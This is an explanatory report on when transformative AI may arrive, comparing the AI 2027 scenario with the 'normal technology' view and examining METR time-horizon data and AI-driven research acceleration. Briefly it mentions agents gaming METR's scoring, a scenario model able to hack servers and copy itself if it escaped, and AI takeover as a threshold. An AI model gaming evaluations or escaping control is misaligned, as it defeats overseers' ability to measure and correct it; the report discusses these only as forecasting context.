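# When transformative AI may arrive, and how far ahead risk analysis should look

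## The disagreement and the terms it uses

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes civilisation on a large scale, for example by doubling the rate of scientific progress. Nobody knows when it will arrive. Some researchers expect it within a few years. Others expect AI's effects to build up over several decades, as those of electricity and the internet did, and doubt that any single date will mark the change.

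People who have to prepare for the risks of AI need an answer sooner than researchers can give one, because preparations are slow. A measure's lead time is the time between deciding on it and its taking effect. Suppose a government decides in late 2026 to set up an inspection body, which needs until late 2032 to recruit staff, obtain legal powers and learn the work. That is early enough if the harm the body exists to prevent becomes possible in 2040, but if the harm becomes possible in 2029, the government would have done better with a cruder measure that took effect sooner. A planning horizon is how far ahead a planner looks when deciding what to do now. A government with a planning horizon of three years would see no benefit in the inspection body.

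The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that waiting for the dispute to end won't help, because the uncertainty will probably last until transformative AI is imminent, when only the bluntest responses will remain. Even modest projects have long lead times. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years from the first plan to any real influence.

### Two texts of April 2025

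Two texts from the same month have come to represent the two sides. One is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; the blogger Scott Alexander; Thomas Larsen; the forecaster Eli Lifland; and Romeo Dean. They predict that superhuman AI will affect the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. Their scenario follows a fictional company whose AI systems do more and more of its research, until they overtake all humans at all tasks during 2027. It has two endings, one in which the race between developers continues and one in which it slows down.

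Many readers took the title of AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the web version explaining that 2027 had been their modal year, the single most likely one. Their median years, by which they thought arrival was as likely as not, were somewhat later. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the authors wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and knew that a vaguer story is more likely to come true.

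The other text is "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI's economic and social effects will take decades to unfold, and that people can and should keep control of AI as a tool. They intend "normal technology" as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat the technology. The term covers technologies as important as electricity and the internet, and Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, stresses that Narayanan and Kapoor never called AI boring or unimportant.

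The two texts answer different questions. Kokotajlo and his co-authors tell one detailed story out of many possible ones. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they regard as the median outcome, attach no probabilities to it, and decline to describe the world that might follow. In a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say the other side often asks them what 2027 will look like, and they answer that it will look much like 2025. When asked about 2035 or 2045, they reply that such detailed scenarios make sense only within the other worldview.

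Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland nonetheless wrote a joint essay with Narayanan and Kapoor, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025. The researcher Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft. The essay grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where participants including Carlini, Larsen and Kapoor looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. The two groups' predictions overlap a good deal for the next few years but diverge sharply after that.

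This report labels two positions, each of which appears in more than one text. The short-timelines view is that transformative AI has a substantial chance of arriving within a few years, mainly because AI will automate AI research. Someone can hold this view and still think a later date is more likely. The normal-technology view is Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's effects will unfold over decades and that people can keep control of AI.

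### What is supposed to arrive

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, and it is best given as a probability distribution over dates. The stated level matters as much as the dates. Kokotajlo has forecast when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has forecast when remote work will be fully automated. A company could meet Kokotajlo's description with a new system it hasn't released, but Erdil's requires employers to have handed the work over to AI, so the two would disagree even if they gave the same year.

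The most demanding level in common use is strong AGI (artificial general intelligence), which means AI that learns, adapts and works on its own at least as well as top human experts at virtually everything, but faster and cheaper. The two groups agreed on roughly this meaning for their Asterisk essay, with "humans in the cloud" as shorthand, but they still disagree about what sort of thing it describes. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think of strong AGI as a system that a company could build. Narayanan and Kapoor think of it as a property of a system and its surroundings together. They do not expect a laboratory alone to produce it, because they think building it would require long feedback from real use.

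Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can see that they will enter the cloud and later climb above it, so they plan for poor visibility. Once the haze starts to thicken around them, they cannot say at which step they entered. He thinks the haze has begun. In February 2026 a piece in *Nature* argued that existing systems already count as AGI, though Ord sets the bar higher. In his view, the term's vagueness is tolerable when planning from a distance but becomes more of a problem as the threshold gets closer. This gives planners a reason to define the threshold by AI's effects on the world.

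Researchers also measure the abilities of existing models. One measure is a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours. Despite the similar name, this measure of current ability is unrelated to a planning horizon.

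### Three dates

Much of the confusion about timelines comes from running together three dates:

- when a capability exists in a laboratory;
- when that capability can cause serious harm;
- when it has changed the economy.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through organisations and the economy, including the changes in work needed to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into stages. Invention produces a new method, innovation turns the method into products, and people then adopt the products and adapt their work and institutions to them. Narayanan gives an example of each stage in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the same thesis. Large language models are the method, and an AI code editor is a product. Early adoption is individuals making simple apps with the editor. The adaptation that might follow is extreme personalisation, which could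 mean people routinely having software made just for themselves.

The joint essay shows how far apart the dates can be. Both groups thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would outscore human experts on every capability benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cited in the technical reports for their leading models of 2025. They roughly agree, then, about when AI might reach this level in the laboratory. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect that for at least the next 50 years there will be many jobs that people do better than the best AI. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland think it more likely than not that AI companies will automate AI research and reach superintelligence within a decade, and superintelligent machines would leave few such jobs. The two groups could accept the same test results in 2028 and still be some forty years apart about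 employment. Both accept that there is a gap between test scores and usefulness at work, but they disagree about how large it is.

Serious harm may come at a very different time from economic change. A criminal can get useful help from a model before hospitals and law firms have reorganised their work. In the *AI 2027* story, the company's safety team finds in January 2027 that a model still in training might be able to hack into servers and copy itself if it escaped, so the dangerous capability appears before the model could affect the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor place the danger later, because they think AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it and that development does not produce them by itself. The dispute is therefore also about where the date of harm falls between the dates of capability and economic change, and the answer may differ from one kind of harm to another.

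Even a careful definition of transformative AI can cover events that might happen at different times. Ord gives several examples of the threshold he has in mind: AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. A takeover would be a harm and mass unemployability is an economic change, but Ord sensibly groups the examples because any of them would disrupt plans that had not yet paid off. On the short-timelines view, they might arrive close together. Someone who holds the normal-technology view could put decades between them, or doubt that a takeover will ever be possible, and would find a single date for "transformative AI" hard to interpret.

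### How "short" and "long" have shifted

The terms "short timelines" and "long timelines" have changed meaning within a few years. In *"Long" Timelines to Advanced AI Have Gotten Crazy Short*, a post on her newsletter *Rising Tide*, Helen Toner (2025) recalls how people used them before ChatGPT was released in late 2022. People with short timelines thought extremely advanced AI might come within their lifetimes, perhaps in as little as 10 or 20 years. They wanted to start at once on safety research, international agreement about which systems were too dangerous to build, and better security at AI companies, because this work could take years or decades. People with long timelines saw no sign of very advanced AI in, say, the next 30 years and preferred to work on existing problems such as bias and surveillance. Toner mentions a 2016 post that used 8,500 words to justify the claim that advanced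 AI had a greater than 10% chance of being developed by 2036.

Many people now call 10 to 20 years a long timeline. Ord's example of a long timeline is Erdil's median of 2045, and his example of a short one is the expectation of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI smarter than almost all humans would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. A forecaster who said "fifteen years" in 2018 and says it again now has gone from having a short timeline to having a long one, though the predicted wait is the same. A "long" timeline is therefore no longer a reason to do nothing, because a measure with a lead time of ten years has to start soon even if Erdil is right.

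The shift is not universal. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Toner's post objected that timelines had shortened in technology circles. The commenter wrote that two months earlier, a room of computational physicists had laughed when someone asked whether AI might soon replace them. Narayanan and Kapoor's 50 years would also have counted as long under the old usage.

Positions on the dates form a spectrum. Even Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who worked together on *AI 2027*, had medians for strong AGI ranging from 2030 to 2035 at the time of the joint essay. Narayanan and Kapoor find a middle ground between the two texts surprisingly hard to construct, because each rests on its own account of how technology changes society, and they warn that a mixture of the two may contradict itself. Their caution seems right to the extent that nobody has described the world that would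 exist in the year a planner gets by averaging two dates. They also suggest that their own essay might already be the middle ground, since their expectations for jobs seem to be at the aggressive end of what economists expect.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

Economists call a decision risky when its odds are known. For example, a person who draws a ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls does not know which colour will come out but can work out a fair bet. If nobody has counted the balls, the odds are unknown. The arrival of transformative AI is even harder to put odds on, because people also disagree about the process that produces the outcome.

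*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study of long-term policy for the research institute RAND, uses the term "deep uncertainty" for such cases. It means that the parties to a decision do not know or cannot agree on at least one of three things: the probabilities, the causal model or the value of outcomes. RAND's current page, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, gives nearly the same definition.

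The dispute about AI easily meets the definition. One group expects progress to accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research, while the other expects bottlenecks outside the AI systems to determine its speed. Kokotajlo publishes a full probability distribution over years, while Narayanan and Kapoor have not tried to put numbers on their view. The groups differ least in their values. Both think that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous and that the spread of useful AI products is generally good.

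People can face deep uncertainty about an event and still estimate its probability. Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years and still calls the timing deeply uncertain. The difficulty appears when someone with his estimate has to agree on a budget with a colleague who says one in fifty and has reasons that Ord cannot dismiss. Each of them can calculate which measure has the best expected result, but they may get different answers, and they can't decide whose estimate to use by calculation alone.

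Lempert and his co-authors therefore advised planners to look for robust policies instead of the best policy for the future they most expect. A robust policy does acceptably well across the plausible futures, even if it is not the best in any one of them. They found that such policies are often adaptive, meaning that they change as information comes in. One way to make a policy adaptive is to choose a signpost, an observation that will trigger a review or a change of plan. For instance, a government might decide today to reopen its AI strategy if a developer reports that its AI systems carry out most of its research without human direction.

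A government would need a way to check such a report. Both groups favour independent auditing of AI developers. The strict form is the frontier AI audit, in which a third party rigorously checks a leading developer's safety and security claims and practices, using non-public information.

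## The case that transformative AI could arrive within a few years

Most people who hold the short-timelines view reason in four steps:

1. AI models complete longer and longer tasks.
2. They take over a growing share of AI research.
3. AI research speeds up.
4. Faster research produces better models, which speed up research again.

All of this could happen inside a few companies, so slow adoption elsewhere in the economy would not necessarily delay it. AI developers call the loop recursive self-improvement, or RSI. The evidence is strongest for the first step and weakest for the last, which is the step the dates mostly depend on.

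### How METR measures time horizons

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, supplies most of the evidence for the first step. Its staff introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because benchmark scores gave little indication of what AI systems could do in practice.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The test suite has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them, and for most tasks it uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI agent, which is a model equipped with tools and able to act over many steps, then makes six attempts at each task. Reviewers check for attempts that gamed the scoring. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results,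 which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The length at which the curve passes through 80% is the 80% time horizon.

A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR has in mind long tasks such as debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

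METR's estimates have risen steeply. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) lists them as 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated at least 16 hours.

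That last figure is a lower bound because METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough. To find the limit of what a model can do, it needs some tasks that the model fails, and it now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The problem had already appeared with Claude Opus 4.6, whose confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

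### From 16 hours to a working year

METR's 2025 paper found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. The old tasks gave 109 days for the same period, so changing the tasks alone shortened the estimate by 20 days. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated some recent time horizon estimates, which suggests that 89 days is a little too short. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months.

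A different method gives about the same figure as Anthropic's. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that a five-point gain corresponds to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double every 4.3 months.

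A person works about 2,000 hours a year, which is 125 times Claude Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon of 16 hours, or about seven doublings. From March 2026, seven doublings would take about 20 months at the fastest rate, 28 at the middle rate and 49 at the slowest. The wait could be shorter because 16 hours is a lower bound, and a true value of 32 hours would remove one doubling. It would be longer for a planner who wanted 80% success instead of 50%. Naam reads Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon as four hours, which leaves nine doublings, and METR finds that the 50% and 80% time horizons follow very similar trends.

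| Doubling time | Growth in a year | 2,000-hour task at 50% success | 2,000-hour task at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17-fold | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4 months | 8-fold | July 2028 | March 2029 |
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | April 2030 | June 2031 |

None of these is a date for transformative AI, because nobody knows how long a time horizon it would require. A developer might automate most of its research with AI that handles month-long tasks, if people could divide the work into pieces of that size. But even AI that handles year-long tasks might lack the judgement that researchers build up over a career. If the trend holds, though, even a tenfold error in the required time horizon moves the date by only 10, 13 or 23 months, depending on the rate.

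Whether the measured tasks resemble real work matters more. METR's tasks have clear goals, and a computer can check the answers. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes further differences that METR itself lists: the tasks involve no other agents, they seldom require careful use of a limited resource, and a single mistake seldom has serious consequences. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when someone judges the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. The people whose completion times set the task lengths were new to each problem. A 2,000-hour task in METR's sense is therefore a year's work for a new hire, and someone who knew the project might finish it much sooner.

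Witkin goes further and argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That seems too strong. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs, though often with weaker data. It found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. So the growth isn't limited to software tasks, but the "16 hours" figure applies to little besides them.

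The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph with a 50% bar does not address reliability at all. Time horizons of 16 hours at 50% and four hours at 80% imply that k is about 1, which gives a 99% time horizon of about ten minutes. METR has too few short tasks to measure 99% time horizons and doesn't publish them, so this figure only illustrates the size of the gap between the 50% and 99% horizons. Failures are also spread unevenly across tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. A company that learned which tasks the model reliably completed could hand those over even if its average success rate stayed poor.

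Naam compares the trend with records of real work. He calculates from data OpenAI and Google have published on their own use of AI that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, a 2,000-hour task would be 13 doublings away, and the dates in the last column of the table would be one and a half to three years later. Naam thinks even those dates are too early, because the task length for 80% success at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

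His comparison is the best available check on the extrapolation, but OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate, whereas METR gives every model the same ones. The researchers may choose harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. They may also learn to pick tasks that suit the agents, which would exaggerate it.

### How much of AI research AI already does

The figures for the second step come almost entirely from the developers. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its products and tools in May 2026. In the second quarter of that year, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

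Anthropic also reported in September 2026 that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to estimate these shares. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from this data that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first 26% was, which seems doubtful if people delegate the easiest work first.

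In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

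Two months later, OpenAI published a more detailed account, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. It estimated that between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. An "intern" in OpenAI's sense therefore still fails at most tasks that would fill a working day. OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement may reflect changes in what researchers delegate. These figures are also compatible with Naam's, because agents can improve quickly on long tasks while still failing too many short ones to reach an 80% success rate.

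An agent's success depends as much on the type of work as on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs, 35% when they launched them and 25% when they wrote code for the systems that run finished models. A common objection to short timelines is that coding is only one part of research, and these results show that AI has not mastered all the coding either.

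The evidence is less precise for parts of research other than coding. OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), those who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed about two months later, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents also struggle with research judgement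 and with planning experiments, and that staff must check finished work closely because it can contain serious mistakes.

An outside test gives a similar impression, though newer models have since overtaken the ones it tested. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR compared the cost of human and AI progress in a public contest where volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors spent roughly $2,500 of working time for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models started from a version that people had already improved 78 times, and each could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. METR also calculated the budget above which human work is better value than each model's, which ranged from $0 to $3,300. The contest's maintainer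 thought about 70% of the AI ideas were usable in principle but found many of them unoriginal.

The overall gain from AI is smaller than the headline speed-ups because the work it doesn't automate still takes as long as before. If AI makes half of a researcher's work four times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the researcher finishes in five-eighths of the old time, a speed-up of 1.6 times. Even if the first half took no time at all, output would only double. Large gains therefore require AI to do nearly all of the work, including choosing what to try.

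### Whether research has sped up

The best outside evidence on the third step appeared on 5 November 2026 in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined unpublished data, including test scores for unreleased models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

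This goes beyond what Anthropic claimed in September. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical document released with the model) gave the speed-up as 1.5 times or more, and the later card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave it as 1.7 times. METR's estimate is higher than the Haiku figure because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration but stresses how uncertain this is, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the change. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause. That does not rule out the economists'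 explanation, because a developer can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

Results from other developers suggest a smaller change. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers, and that other ways of analysing the Anthropic data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) notes that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the index. That is only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the industry since late 2024. Anthropic's progress has probably sped up, but these results do not yet show a doubling across the industry.

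Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

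Staff reports are a poor guide to how much AI speeds up a company's work. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed-up does not carry over to the whole company. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in May, citing its small sample and the way it framed its questions. People can even mistake a slowdown for a speed-up. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, which Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 of their own tasks. They believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Today's tools are far better, so the trial no longer shows how AI affects productivity, but it is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

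The finding matters for policy even at the lower estimates. Anthropic's safety rules include an early-warning threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

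### Whether the gain feeds back

Doubling the pace of progress would bring the dates forward, but it would lead to explosive progress only if each gain brought the next one sooner. That could fail to happen if ideas get harder to find or computing power runs short.

In a simple model, whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The model assumes that AI does all the research, that computing power is no constraint, and that the amount of research grows in proportion to the efficiency of AI software, meaning what a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. If r is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 70% as long as the one before, so progress accelerates. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is one half, each doubling takes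 twice as long as the last, so progress slows even though AI does all the work. No developer has handed all its research to AI, so nobody has been able to observe r under these conditions.

Computing power matters because researchers test ideas by training models. Ten times as many AI researchers sharing the same chips could not run ten times as many experiments of the same size. They could choose better experiments, make them smaller and catch mistakes earlier, and the dispute is over how much computing power this would save. In a survey, OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The researchers seem to value the agents highly but find computing power harder to spare than colleagues.

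METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and saw no evidence of a significant one over the next 12 months in algorithms, data or computing power for training and experiments. METR says its view changed several times as more information came in, and it isn't confident in the result. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind the finding. Mowshowitz takes the finding to mean that full recursive self-improvement could, on a naive extrapolation, be less than a year away. The finding doesn't support that conclusion, because the absence of a bottleneck while people still supply most of the ideas doesn't show what would happen once AI supplied them.

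### How the AI Futures model turns trends into dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, combines all of this in a computer model. The model starts with effective compute, which counts both the computing power used in training and the efficiency of the software. It then uses METR's trend to link effective compute to time horizons. The forecasters choose the time horizon at which AI could do all of a developer's coding, and the model's first result is the estimated date when AI reaches it.

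In the model, AI starts speeding up research before that date. At each step, the model combines human and AI coding work with the available computing power to estimate how many experiments a developer can run. It multiplies this by "research taste", the skill of choosing the most informative experiments, which AI also acquires over time. The resulting research effort raises software efficiency, but the same effort produces smaller gains as ideas get harder to find. Higher efficiency raises effective compute, so the next step begins with better AI. The forecasters run the simulation many times with different assumptions to get a range of dates.

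The model therefore includes all three common objections: coding is only one input, experiments need computing power, and ideas get harder to find. But the data do not determine how large each effect is, so the forecasters have to use their judgement. They must also decide whether each doubling of the time horizon takes as long as the last or a little less. Assuming that each takes less time brings the dates forward considerably, because the time horizon then grows faster than any exponential. METR compared several curves with its data up to March 2025 and found that a plain exponential fitted much better than an accelerating curve of this kind.

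Observers disagree about how the original *AI 2027* forecast is doing. Mowshowitz writes that research at Anthropic has sped up several months earlier than in the scenario. Naam calculates that the scenario overstates the length of task that AI can complete in real work by a factor of more than 100. Both could be right, because Mowshowitz is looking at how fast one company's benchmark scores rise, while Naam is looking at how much ordinary work its competitors can trust AI to do.

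## The case that AI will spread like earlier technologies

Benchmark scores can rise quickly inside one company while the work that other companies entrust to AI grows slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this gap to last for decades. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay they accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and they argue that the effects would be gradual even if research on new methods became arbitrarily fast. The delay comes mostly from the later stages on the path from laboratory to economy. Narayanan's slides match each stage with the obstacles that slow it and the evidence that can track it:

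| Stage | What slows it | How to track it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Researchers crowd around the same ideas | Benchmarks |
| Products | Capable systems are still unreliable, and the last stretch of development is hard | Uplift studies, which test whether professionals work better with the product |
| Early adoption | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous | Surveys of use |
| Reorganisation of work | Organisations, laws and norms change slowly | Economic indicators |

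Their case depends least on the first stage. They note that AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and that a study of over a billion citations found that new ideas break through less easily in fields that publish more papers. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the essay, the AI Futures Project agrees that conformity could one day slow AI research but thinks the field is advancing very quickly for now. The evidence from METR and Epoch AI supports the reply on the current pace.

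### What "normal" does not mean

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI's effects would be slow whatever happened to capabilities, but some readers thought they had predicted that AI would stop improving. In the guide they later published in AI as Normal Technology, they describe a surge of interest in their essay after GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025. They found this strange, because neither a weak release nor a breakthrough would be evidence for or against their view. They make one exception in a footnote, where they say they think they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic is a step in that direction, though people still supply most of the ideas there.

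A technology can be "normal" and still be unpredictable. The guide gives the example of a forecast of AI up to 2026 that Kokotajlo published in 2021. His predictions about the technology were remarkably accurate, but those about its social effects were mostly wrong in direction, as he has acknowledged. AI companions surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people had expected did not happen. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody can tell what AI's social effects will be in three to five years, even if the technology stops improving today. Someone who accepts their view should therefore not expect a few quiet decades.

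The guide also separates an economic argument from a safety argument, which readers tend to treat as one. The economic argument is that more capable AI will not remove the obstacles to diffusion. The safety argument is that people can control AI without first solving alignment, the problem of giving an AI system goals that match what people want. The two have little in common, so a planner can believe that hospitals will need decades to reorganise and still doubt that anyone could control a very capable AI system.

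### From method to product

Where mistakes can do serious harm, safety concerns limit how quickly AI is adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay illustrates the danger of more complex models with the software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found.

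Products also have to improve through real-world use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human in a few hours by playing against itself, and losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in harder conditions and the new data improves the software again. But that loop took more than two decades, because safety limited how much developers could expand the driving at each step.

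Narayanan and Kapoor call this the gap between capability and reliability. In a 2026 paper, they and others proposed that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged (summarised in Berkman Klein Center, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026). Accuracy alone doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time, as GPT-5 often did in METR's tests, or at random. If its failures are random, someone has to check everything it does.

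Another obstacle is tacit knowledge, which people in an organisation have but have never written down, so an AI system cannot learn it by reading. Developers may have to repeat the cycle of trial and correction in every sector, and sometimes in every organisation, while privacy concerns limit what they can carry over from one customer to the next. Other knowledge doesn't exist yet, such as whether a new drug or economic policy works. Finding out requires testing it on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that societies will, or should, allow many more such experiments to suit AI developers.

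The AI Futures Project says most of these delays arise because current AI needs far more data than people do. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. The group sees no reason to assume that AI will never learn as efficiently as people do, or more efficiently. ChatGPT already has a few hundred million conversations a day, and a more efficient learner might gain a good deal of social knowledge from them.

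This is a good answer on self-driving cars and a fair one on tacit knowledge, but fast learning would do less to shorten safety testing. An AI that learns quickly would still have to wait for the results of a drug trial. An examiner can license a teenager after a short test because people who pass it usually cope with roads they haven't seen, but nobody can assume the same of a new AI model.

The two sides also disagree about which users will determine how fast AI spreads. The AI Futures Project argues that it will be the boldest, and that Narayanan and Kapoor look at hospitals and courts, which are unusually cautious. The history of self-driving cars suggests otherwise. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Waymo deployed its cars conservatively and now leads the industry in safety, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, which had a notoriously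 lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. But the essay treats social media as a case that went differently. Crashes are visible and easy to blame on someone, but companies that take more risks may well succeed where the harm is diffuse.

### Why test scores mislead

GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is very weak evidence that it could practise law, because the exam tests recalling and applying memorised information, while lawyers spend their days on other things. This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

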